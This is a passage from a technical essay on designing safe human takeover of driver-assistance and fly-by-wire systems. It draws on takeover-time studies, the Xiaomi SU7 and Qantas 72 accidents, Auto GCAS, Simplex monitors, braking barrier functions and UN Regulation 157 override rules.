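Slower responses in simulators are not proof that simulators slow everyone down, because the type of driver and the task differ too. Manufacturers' test drivers are trained to supervise a prototype and expect it to fail, while many simulator participants were reading or playing a game when the request came. Simulators may slow responses somewhat because nobody can get hurt in one, but repetition and the expectation of a test tend to speed them up. Zhang and colleagues included only five studies in real cars, too few to determine the simulator's effect. They regard simulator results as better evidence of which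 conditions slow drivers down than of the exact number of seconds.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers the missing group, ordinary owners on real roads. Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models, each covering the ten seconds before and after an assistance system disengaged. About two thirds of the clips involve the manufacturer's own system, and the rest involve openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai.

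The cars were at Level 2, so their drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without a request. The dataset therefore does not provide takeover times that can be compared with the simulator results, but it does show how control passed to the driver and how the gap to the vehicle ahead changed.

Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers involving turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206. Where the driver braked or steered, the first input came before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, although the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In 2,031 events, the gap to the vehicle ahead was still closing when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. For takeovers that involved braking, the average time to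 collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

These figures do not mean that drivers made matters worse, because a conflict was already developing in all 2,031 events, and some further loss of margin is normal even when a driver brakes well. Suppose a car is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 40 m ahead, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. Braking 1.25 m/s² harder than the vehicle in front is just enough to avoid hitting it. The time to collision starts to rise only when that difference exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which here is 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle in front will therefore avoid the collision, but the time to collision will still fall at first. Wang and Zhou note that their data cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

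The finding still matters for the time-budget test because it shows that danger can grow after the driver's first input. By the paper's estimate, about a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved five seconds after disengagement. A designer who stops counting when the driver touches the brake leaves out part of the response. However, the 1.2 seconds does not belong in the sum, because it marks the lowest point of an average curve and depends partly on what the vehicle in front did.

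The clips also show how the detection term can fail. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of them, that vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data. The recordings do not show which component was responsible. A car that fails to detect a vehicle cannot warn about it, so the driver has a chance to intervene in time only if they are already looking at the road.

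Much of the dataset comes from people who volunteered their recordings, most of them in North America. They may know more about driver assistance than the average owner, so the results may not hold for drivers in general.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers often take over quickly in emergencies, when they have the least time to look around. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues at 120 km/h, drivers given five seconds before the system reached its limit responded in 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for drivers given seven. Zhang and colleagues cite that experiment among several in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. A driver who swerves within a second may not have checked whether the next lane is clear.

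Takeover quality therefore needs separate measurements, such as the lowest time to collision, the hardest braking and how far the car strays from its lane. These can conflict, since hard braking may preserve the gap ahead but give the driver behind less room to stop. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which takeover time and quality appeared to be independent, and another in which drivers needed about 40 seconds to stabilise the car. Stabilising the car is a much higher standard than touching the brake, and a car drifting slightly in its lane may not be in danger. But a driver who has responded to the request may still need time before driving normally.

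Designers can allow for this by adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies recommended with the takeover times the same studies had measured. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, for a recommended budget of nearly 9 seconds. These figures are a rough guide because several studies gave only a range of times and the studies used different criteria for an acceptable takeover.

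Giving drivers more time to take over does not always help. They may treat a very early request as a false alarm because they look up and see nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes improve with a longer time budget up to a point and then get worse, but they offer this only as a qualitative pattern and do not identify the best length.

### Designing for the slow tail

The average response time is a poor guide to how many drivers will respond too late. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on unusually slow responses, and they found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82).

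A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to represent such times. The logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve, which gives the times themselves a long tail on the slow side. Take an illustrative distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma, the spread on the logarithmic scale, of 0.6. The takeover time at any percentile is

t = 2.5 × exp(0.6z)

where z is the corresponding point on the standard bell curve: 0 for the median, 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. The table adds the distance a car travelling at 130 km/h would need if it braked at 5 m/s² after the driver responded.

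| Drivers who respond in time | Takeover time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 s | 221 m |
| 95% | 6.7 s | 372 m |
| 99% | 10.1 s | 495 m |

The mean of this distribution is 3.0 seconds. A designer who allowed exactly that long would leave out 38% of drivers.

The tail is sensitive to sigma, and 0.6 is on the high side. In the 14 studies that reported both mean and median takeover times, the mean averaged 1.123 times the median, which in a lognormal distribution corresponds to a sigma of about 0.48. The 95th percentile would then be 5.5 seconds and the 99th 7.6. But the people in those studies knew they were in an experiment, so a wider spread is a reasonable allowance for drivers who are tired or absorbed in a film. Nobody has measured the 99th percentile for ordinary owners well enough to give a precise figure.

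If a stationary obstacle is 150 m ahead of the motorway car at 130 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² again leaves about 0.5 seconds to respond, and less than 1% of the drivers in this distribution would respond in time. Braking at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, leaves 1.9 seconds, and about two thirds of the drivers would still respond too late. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, that share rises to 77%.

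These results do not depend on the long tail, because the median driver is already too slow. Reducing sigma to 0.48 makes the outcome slightly worse, with 72% of drivers missing the 1.9-second deadline, because fewer are exceptionally fast. Some drivers might steer around the obstacle instead of stopping, but a designer cannot assume that the next lane will be empty.

When the time budget is shorter than the slowest drivers need to respond, the design cannot rely on the driver as the safeguard. The driver may still help, and the car should allow it, but the safety case has to work without that help.

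The share of slow responders a time budget should cover depends on how often the situation arises and how serious a failure would be. If a fleet of cars makes 1,000 urgent takeover requests a day, a budget long enough for 99% of drivers still leaves ten late responses a day. No percentile covers a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues mention sleeping drivers as one reason their averages cannot establish a safe time budget, and they decline to propose one. Designers take a further risk when they assume a response time without testing it, as Boeing did with the pilots of the 737 MAX.

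A car that fails the test could pass by driving more slowly. With a detection range of 150 m and braking at 5 m/s², it could travel no faster than about 64 km/h to give 95% of these drivers time to respond, or about 47 km/h for 99%. Few people would want to use a system that slow on an open motorway.

Earlier detection is more practical where the hazard has a warning sign or appears on a map. If the motorway car detects a roadworks sign 1 km before the lane closure, its driver has about 24 seconds to respond and start braking. Nearly everyone in the illustrative distribution would respond in that time, which is close to the slowest unhurried time Eriksson and Stanton observed. If the car misses the sign and first detects the barrier at 150 m, the driver has half a second. A person can therefore be the safeguard for roadworks the car identifies well in advance, but obstacles it detects late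 need another safeguard.

A car might also estimate how quickly its driver will respond and issue the takeover request earlier if the driver is likely to be slow. DeepTake, a system that Pakdamanian and colleagues built, uses eye movements, heart rate, skin response and vehicle data to sort drivers into three classes of takeover time. In a simulator study, it chose the right class 93% of the time. That may help with planned takeovers, although an error rate of 7% is large when the aim is to protect the slowest 1% or 5%. Better predictions cannot help with an obstacle at the limit of the sensors' range, because the car cannot issue the request any earlier.

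### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

A fatal crash in China provides a test case for the rule. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, using a driver-assistance function called Navigate on Autopilot (NOA). Roadworks had closed part of the carriageway, and traffic had to cross to the opposite side. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and the three university students on board died.

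Xiaomi published a summary of the car's log three days later. Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident”* reproduces it in translation:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alarm |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; car starts to slow |
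| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Collision |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call triggered |

The last speed the car recorded before the impact was about 97 km/h.

The driver took over roughly one second after the warning, faster than about 94% of drivers in the illustrative distribution. The impact came roughly two to four seconds after the warning, which is as precise as the log allows because it records times only to the second. TechNode (2025) puts the interval at no more than three seconds. A Chinese newspaper article, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), reports that the warning came about 64 m before the obstacle, without giving a source. If the car slowed evenly from 116 to 97 km/h, it would have covered 64 m in 2.2 seconds, which is near the short end of the log's range.

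The table applies the time-budget formula to three possible intervals. It treats the car as holding 116 km/h until the driver brakes, which slightly understates the time available because the car had already begun to slow by itself. A negative number means the car was already too close to stop in time.

| Warning to impact | Distance at warning | Time left to start braking at 5 m/s² | At 8 m/s² |
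|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 64 m | −1.2 s | 0.0 s |
| 3 s | 89 m | −0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 s | 118 m | 0.4 s | 1.7 s |

With 64 m left, an instant emergency stop at 8 m/s² would barely have been enough. With 118 m left, a driver who took over after one second and immediately braked as hard as possible might have stopped in time. This driver pressed the pedal only about a third of the way, so on that reading the takeover was fast but the braking was too weak.

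Whichever interval is right, the driver had far less than the 6.7 seconds that would cover 95% of the illustrative drivers. Under the design rule, a person alerted by that warning could not be the safeguard. The warning time was also well short of Chinese government guidelines, which TechNode says suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control.

The calculation covers only the time after the obstacle warning. A driver using an assistance system is supposed to watch the road throughout, and one who did might have noticed the roadworks earlier. The distraction alarm and the steering-wheel warning suggest that this driver had been inattentive earlier in the trip, but both came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning. The published log doesn't record where the driver was looking just before the obstacle warning, or when the roadworks became visible.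 The log also comes from the manufacturer, whose system was under scrutiny. Police were still investigating when Shen reported the company's account in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*.

By July 2025, Chinese regulators were finalising stricter safety rules for driver assistance in response to the crash, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). The SU7 had automatic emergency braking, which could in principle have acted without waiting for the driver, but the Chinese newspaper reports that it did not trigger.

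## Enforcing limits automatically

When a person cannot respond within the time budget, a computer has to keep the system inside its limits. The designer must then decide whether the person can overrule the computer. A hard limit holds however far the pilot pulls the stick or the driver presses the pedal. A soft limit makes the control harder to move, but a person who persists can exceed it.

In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris associate hard limits with Airbus and soft ones with Boeing. Both manufacturers use similar sensors to compare the pilot's command with the limits. On an Airbus, the computer alters an excessive command before it reaches the control surfaces. The pilot of a Boeing 777 feels extra resistance, but the computer passes the command on if the pilot keeps pushing.

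### Airbus and Boeing protections

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Engineers call the rule that converts a stick movement into a response a control law. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau report on an Airbus A330 accident, the aircraft has three levels of control law. Normal law includes all the protections. Certain failures switch the aircraft to alternate law, which drops some protections, including the one against stalling. Further failures switch it to direct law, in which the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, with no limits.

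These are typical limits for the A320 and A330 families:

| Quantity | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | 67° at full stick; returns to 33° when the pilot lets go | Depends on the failure | No limit |
| Pitch (nose above or below the horizon) | 30° up, or 25° at low speed; 15° down | Usually no limit | No limit |
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g; +2 g to 0 g with slats extended | As in normal law | No limit |
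| Angle of attack | Maximum depends on weight and configuration | No hard limit | No limit |

SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists one more protection in normal law, against excessive speed. According to Airbus (2023), the bank limit is meant to prevent the aircraft from turning upside down, and the load-factor limit is meant to protect its structure. The two limits are consistent with each other, because a level turn banked at 67 degrees requires the wings to produce lift of about 2.5 times the aircraft's weight.

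Stall protection limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In normal flight, pulling the stick back commands a load factor. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the stick's position sets that angle instead. Pulling fully back commands the largest angle the computer allows, and letting go returns the wing to the threshold angle. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can therefore pull the stick fully back and get close to the best available climb without stalling.

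On the 777, the control wheel starts to push back when the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees. (Young and colleagues give the figure as 3.5 degrees, which must be a misprint, since airliners routinely bank at 25.) The control column also becomes heavier if the pilot keeps pulling as the aircraft slows below its minimum manoeuvring speed. In both cases, a pilot with a reason to continue can do so by using more force.

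### China Airlines 006

China Airlines Flight 006 is the usual example in favour of pilot authority. In February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles when it lost power in one engine northwest of San Francisco, then rolled and dived. It fell about 30,000 feet (9,000 m) before the crew regained control at roughly 10,000 feet. The recovery put about 5 g on the aircraft, twice its design limit, and damaged the tail, but everyone survived.

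Young and colleagues argue that hard protection would have made this recovery impossible, because the crew had to exceed the envelope to pull out of the dive. They also give the opposing argument, which Airbus has made, that hard protection would have stopped the aircraft from entering it.

The claim that recovery would have been impossible looks too strong. At a constant speed v and load factor n, an aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle γ loses this much height:

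height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

Pulling out of a vertical dive at 200 m/s takes about 900 m of altitude at 5 g and about 2,100 m at 2.5 g. The crew of Flight 006 had around 3,000 m left, so they might have recovered within a 2.5 g limit. This estimate is rough because an aircraft's speed changes during the pull-out and a disoriented crew would not fly it perfectly.

Airbus has also made some allowance for extreme attitudes. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, a set of notes for pilots, describes a separate control law that engages if the aircraft banks beyond 125 degrees or its nose drops more than 30 degrees below the horizon. That law removes every protection except the load-factor limit, so the pilot could roll upright and raise the nose, but the computers would still prevent a 5 g pull.

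The Airbus argument depends on normal law being available when the trouble starts. If a failure has already put the aircraft in alternate law, the pilot may not have stall protection during the emergency, as happened on Air France 447.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The aircraft was still in normal law, so its stall protection was working.

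The NTSB found that the protection was active from 150 feet until touchdown because the aircraft was flying so slowly. In the last 50 feet, the captain flared, pulling the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the landing, without any risk of a stall. Without the protection, he would have had to judge how far to pull while landing on water without engine power.

But the aircraft did not raise its nose as far as it could have. It touched down at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees, although the maximum for its weight and configuration was 17.5 degrees. Features within the protection had weakened the captain's command. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

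The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the aircraft had delivered maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time. That conclusion is consistent with the unused 3.5 degrees only if "maximum performance" means the most the protection would allow. A higher nose might have softened the impact, but it would also have reduced the margin before a stall.

The captain also had little information about what the computer was doing. Airbus's training did not mention that the protection could weaken a pilot's command, and the NTSB recommended adding this. The A320 gives no warning of low speed through the feel of the stick. Ground-proximity alerts take priority over its spoken low-speed warning, and 15 of them sounded during the last 300 feet of the descent. On a 777, the column would have become heavier. A designer can provide both a hard limit and such a cue.

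### Qantas 72

A hard limit can cause an emergency if the computer acts on false data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of its three air data units began sending false values in short spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the aircraft nose-down, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

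The computers had three independent measurements of angle of attack, and two of them were correct throughout. The ATSB report explains how the false one got through:

1. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed too far from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. They did not use the middle of the three values because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. In a sideslip, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left.
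3. If sensor 1 or 2 suddenly deviated, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of that time, they accepted the next average without checking it against the third sensor.

A spike shorter than a second did not trigger rejection under step 1, but it started the 1.2-second hold. If another spike was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted it. In the investigators' reconstruction, sensor 1 then gave 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 gave the true value of 2.3, for an average of about 26 degrees.

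At 26 degrees, the aircraft would have been stalling, so two protective functions responded together. One could move the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by up to 4 degrees and the other by up to 6, and together they moved them 10 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back immediately, but his stick had no effect for about two seconds, during which the aircraft dropped about 150 feet. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

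Having three sensors therefore gave less protection than expected. Using the middle value would have eliminated these spikes but reintroduced the sideslip problem. Airbus has since changed the algorithm, and ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that false data from any one of the three units no longer affects it.

The designers had also limited the harm that a mistaken intervention could do. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second. The other function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet when the stall protection alone activated, even if the crew did nothing. Partly because of these restrictions, investigators classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic".

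The Qantas 72 failure was also the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is a low rate for a dangerous fault. Stall protection may also have prevented accidents during those hours, though nobody can count them directly. Qantas 72 is strong evidence against letting a computer act on poorly checked data, but weaker evidence against hard limits in general. Boeing, after all, later gave the 737 MAX an automatic nose-down function, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor.

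### Comparing the accident records

Young and colleagues tried to compare the two approaches by counting the modern automated aircraft destroyed over about 20 years. They attributed nine losses to a mismatch between people and automation, six of them Airbus and three Boeing. Of the other 16 losses, six were Airbus and ten were Boeing. They call the analysis coarse because it doesn't account for how many aircraft each manufacturer had in service or how often they flew.

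Another problem with using these figures against hard limits is that several of the six Airbus accidents, as the paper describes them, involved pilots who misunderstood an autopilot mode, which can happen with either kind of limit. The clearest case of protection blocking a manoeuvre is a heavy but non-fatal landing at Bilbao in 2001, when the computers prevented the crew's attempt to abort.

The paper also attributes the 1988 crash of an A320 at an air show in Habsheim, France, to the computer misreading the pilot's intentions. The French investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had flown too low and too slowly with the engines at idle. The count therefore cannot show which approach is safer.

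### Hard and soft limits in cars

Cars already have both hard and soft limits. Anti-lock brakes release a wheel that is about to lock, however hard the driver presses the pedal, and electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Most adaptive cruise control yields as soon as the driver brakes or accelerates. Young and colleagues suggest using hard limits only where the right response does not depend on context. A locked wheel reduces steering control on almost any road, and a computer can detect one without information about where the driver is going.

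Speed limits are harder to enforce in this way. Suppose a driver is overtaking a tractor when another car appears ahead. Accelerating past the speed limit for a few seconds may be safer than braking beside the tractor, but a hard speed limiter would prevent it. Young and colleagues also object to an override button, because finding it takes time. A softer alternative is a pedal that stiffens above the limit, which the driver can override by pressing harder. By their account, this design was passed over because being easy to override seemed a safety shortcoming.

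There was a real case for a hard limiter. The paper cites an estimate by Carsten and Tate that automatic speed restriction could prevent up to 37% of injury accidents, although Young and colleagues think this leaves out any crashes the limiter might cause. The European Union has since required speed assistance in all new cars, starting in July 2024, but the driver must be able to override it.

The motorway car can block the system from switching on when the road is the wrong type, since the driver loses only some convenience if the map is wrong. Automatic emergency braking needs more care, because if the car brakes hard for a shadow at 130 km/h, the lorry behind may hit it.

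### Automatic ground collision avoidance

An automated system can reduce unwanted interventions by waiting until the person has almost no time left to act. In *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, Atkins (2009) proposes that the human operator keep final authority until the risk becomes grave. The computer would then intervene just in time, and only to restore a safe state. If there is time, it would warn the operator first.

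The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a system that works much like this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have become disoriented, fixed their attention on a target or lost consciousness in a tight turn. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to any warning. Auto GCAS works as follows:

1. It finds the aircraft's position and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
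2. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, starting now.
3. It adds a margin for errors in the map, the position and the prediction.
4. If waiting any longer would bring that path into the ground or the margin above it, the system carries out the recovery.
5. When the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

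The pilot can override the recovery at any time, since they may know that the map or the position is wrong. If the pilot is unconscious, the recovery continues without being overridden.

The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions". Collision avoidance came last because fighter pilots dive towards the ground deliberately, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. An activation counts as a nuisance if it comes while a competent pilot would still be comfortable continuing the manoeuvre. The system therefore has to act later than an alert pilot would, but early enough to avoid the ground.

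That leaves a narrow interval. By the pull-out formula, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s loses about 450 m in a 5 g pull-out once it is upright. It descends another 177 m for every second the system waits. If the pilot would normally begin to recover with a second to spare, the margin in step 3 has to fit within those 177 m. A large error in the terrain map would make it impossible to avoid both nuisance activations and collisions.

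The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to operational F-16s in 2014. By 2019, when its developers received the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, one of which had two people on board. Later counts put the total at about a dozen aircraft. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive.

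A count of saves always depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Here that judgement is fairly secure, because the system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. The count omits crashes the system failed to prevent and activations that were not needed, so it is not a success rate. The ground is also not a typical hazard, because it stays in one place and engineers can map it in advance, unlike a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway.

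### A monitor and a verified backup

Auto GCAS can protect a pilot by checking only whether its own recovery would still work, so it doesn't need to predict what the pilot will do next. Engineers use the same approach for software that is too complex to verify, such as a neural network that plans a car's path.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general version called Simplex. It has three parts:

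- A complex controller does the normal work. Nobody has proved that it is safe.
- A simple backup controller may perform worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states, called the recoverable region.
- A monitor checks whether the next command could take the system out of the recoverable region. If it could, the monitor hands control to the backup.

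For a car, the backup might keep the car in its lane and brake. At 130 km/h with a clear road ahead, the car is well inside the recoverable region, so the monitor lets the neural network drive. As the car approaches a stationary queue, the monitor has to switch while the backup can still stop in time, even if the neural network would have braked perfectly well.

To argue that the system is safe, engineers then have to show that the backup works throughout the recoverable region, that the monitor switches in time, and that the switch itself does not fail, but not that the complex controller always makes good decisions. ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard first published in 2017, sets out this approach under the name run-time assurance, which means checking safety during operation in addition to testing beforehand.

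Simplex shifts the difficulty to designing a safe backup controller. A backup that can only brake is adequate when the car is approaching a stationary queue, but may be dangerous on ice or when a lorry is close behind. The designer also has to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If the complex controller proposes the same unsafe command again, the car could switch repeatedly between the two. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the complex controller offers little protection if that camera is faulty.

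### A braking filter

A barrier function is a way of calculating how close a system is to leaving the recoverable region. It gives a number, h, that is positive inside the region and zero at its boundary. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple choice is the distance left over after braking:

h = gap − v × delay − v²/(2a)

Suppose the gap is 60 m, the speed 20 m/s (72 km/h), the braking delay 0.5 seconds and the deceleration 5 m/s². The car travels 10 m during the delay and 40 m while braking, so h is 10 m. The car covers those 10 m in half a second, so the filter must command the brakes within that time, whatever the driver or the software is doing. If the filter waits the full half second, the car stops exactly at the obstacle, so a real design would subtract a few more metres from h.

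The simplest filter does nothing until h reaches zero, then brakes at 5 m/s². A smoother one limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α. As h gets smaller, the permitted rate of fall gets smaller too, so h can approach zero but not cross it. If u is the car's deceleration, h changes at a rate of −v + u(delay + v/a). Substituting this into the condition gives the least braking that the filter must apply:

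u ≥ (v − αh)/(delay + v/a)

With α set to 1 per second, the car in the example must already be braking at (20 − 10)/4.5, or about 2.2 m/s². With α set to 2, no braking is required yet, so the filter does not intervene. A lower α causes earlier and gentler braking, which the driver is more likely to find a nuisance, while a higher α delays intervention but requires harder braking later. The filter changes nothing if the driver is already braking hard enough.

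This calculation treats the half-second delay as a reserve rather than modeling it exactly. It also assumes the car can always brake at 5 m/s² and the obstacle stays still. If the obstacle is a moving car, the formula needs that car's speed and an assumption about how hard it might brake.

### Errors in the sensed state

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the values in the formula are correct. In the braking example, modest errors are enough to cause a crash. The table assumes that the filter waits until its calculated h reaches zero.

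| Error | Shortfall in stopping distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Gap is 5 m shorter than measured | 5 m | 25 km/h |
| Speed is 20 m/s but the sensor gives 19 | 4.4 m | 24 km/h |
| Brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 10 m | 32 km/h |

One solution is to calculate h for the worst case within the sensors' possible error. Sarah Dean, Andrew Taylor and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 as the measurement-robust barrier function, which adds a margin based on the largest expected error. If a measured gap of 60 m could be 5 m too long and a measured speed of 20 m/s could be 1 m/s too low, the designer uses 55 m and 21 m/s. This reduces h from 10 m to 0.4 m, so the filter has to brake almost at once. Poor sensors therefore make the filter intervene earlier, often unnecessarily.

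The designer still has to find a credible bound on the error, which is difficult for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues used a statistical method called conformal prediction, which compares the network's estimates with known true values in test data, then calculates a bound that should hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method needs no detailed model of the network, but its guarantee depends on the conditions in use resembling those in the test data, so a bound calculated from clear-weather data may be wrong in fog.

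Neither method helps if the error is far outside the bound. On Qantas 72, one sensor was wrong by about 48 degrees, and a margin that wide would have made the stall protection useless. A camera that misses a stopped lorry gives no gap to put into the formula. Designers have to handle such faults separately, by comparing independent sensors and deciding in advance what the system should do when they disagree.

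### Choosing between hard and soft limits

A designer can decide how to enforce each limit by considering how reliable the data is, how much time is available and how much harm a wrong intervention could do. A soft limit is useful only if the person has time to feel the resistance and decide whether to push through it. Without that time, it protects only someone who was about to stop anyway.

Designers have to consider both how reliable the data are and how much harm a wrong intervention would do. A false reading once a month might be tolerable if it prevents a system from switching on, but not if it makes a car brake hard in fast traffic. A designer can sometimes reduce the harm by restricting how far or how long the computer may intervene, as Airbus did below 500 feet. If the data are unreliable, a person has no time to act, and a wrong intervention would be dangerous, neither kind of limit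 is good enough, and the remaining choice is to narrow the operating envelope, usually by slowing down.

| Sensor reliability | Time for a person to respond? | Cost of a wrong intervention | Suitable design | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Low | Hard limit | Anti-lock brakes |
| High | No | High | Automatic action at the last moment, with an override | Auto GCAS |
| High | Yes | Low | Hard limit if nobody has a good reason to exceed it; otherwise soft | Refusing to switch on outside motorways |
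| High | Yes | High | Soft limit | Bank resistance on the 777 |
| Low | No | Low | Brief or weak automatic action, with a second sensor to confirm it | Light braking for a possible obstacle |
| Low | No | High | Narrower operating envelope | Lower maximum speed in fog |
| Low | Yes | Low or high | Warning only | Speed-limit alert based on an old map |

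## Designing the override

The control that lets a pilot cancel an Auto GCAS recovery has to work in a steep dive with a second or two to spare, so its designer has to specify much more than a button. An override has to meet six requirements:

1. The person can reach it from whatever position the automation allows them to sit in.
2. They recognise it without searching. The best candidates are things people do anyway in an emergency, such as braking.
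3. It takes effect within the time budget, counting both the time to operate it and the machine's response.
4. It does not depend on the part that has failed.
5. People are unlikely to trigger it by accident.
6. It leaves the system in a state that the person can identify and control.

Some requirements for an override conflict. A driver can quickly hit a large button on the steering wheel, but a sleeve can also press it by accident. If the button needs a one-second press to prevent that, a car at 130 km/h travels 36 m before the override takes effect. Designers usually provide a protected switch for unhurried use and let the driver override the system with the ordinary controls in an emergency.

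### The rules in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 distinguishes overriding the lane-keeping system from switching it off. It requires an off switch that stays visible while the system is active. The manufacturer has to protect the switch against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The driver must also be steering when switching the system off, so the switch has to be on the steering wheel or the car has to confirm that the driver is holding the wheel.

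The driver's other inputs have these effects:

| Driver's input | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steers above a set force and duration while holding the wheel | Overrides the steering; system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system, holding the wheel | Overrides the speed control; system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system, hands off the wheel | Overrides the speed control; system keeps steering and requests a takeover |
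| Accelerates, hands off the wheel | May override the speed control, within the regulation's safety limits; takeover request |
| Uses the turn signal | Takeover request |
| Takes hold of the wheel during a takeover request, while attentive | System switches off |

No other input may switch the system off. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching off until the risk of collision has passed. For severe failures, the manufacturer may propose different rules but must show the assessor that they work.

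The rule on braking prevents a gap in control. When a driver looks up from a film and stamps on the brake, the car brakes immediately. If the system also switched off at that point, as most cruise controls do, nobody would be steering.

A steering override needs a threshold because a knee or a sleeping driver's arm can turn the wheel. The regulation makes this threshold depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if the car has confirmed that they are looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head in a way that fits driving. The regulation gives no figures for force or duration, so the manufacturer chooses them and justifies the choice.

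Suppose an attentive driver sees a mattress in the lane and needs to move the car 1 m sideways. At a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², that takes 0.7 seconds. If the system first waits for 0.3 seconds of sustained force, the car travels another 11 m forward before it is clear. A sleeping driver needs the delay because their arm could slump onto the wheel. If the slump produces 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration for half a second, the car is left drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s and crosses the lane marking about two seconds after the slump began.

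The regulation also lets the system reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. When a driver steers towards a lorry alongside, for example, the car can stay in its lane. This exception makes the driver's general right to override at any time depend on the sensors. If the radar shows a lorry that isn't there, the car could block a swerve the driver needs, much as the flight computers on Qantas 72 ignored the captain's stick for two seconds. The clause also makes no allowance for a driver who accepts a scrape with the car alongside to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Since suppression is optional, a manufacturer with unreliable side sensors would do better to leave it out.

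Once the system is off, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser function that continues to steer or control the speed. This rule protects a driver who believes the car is fully under manual control. Emergency braking and stability control remain available, and the car may withdraw its steering support gradually.

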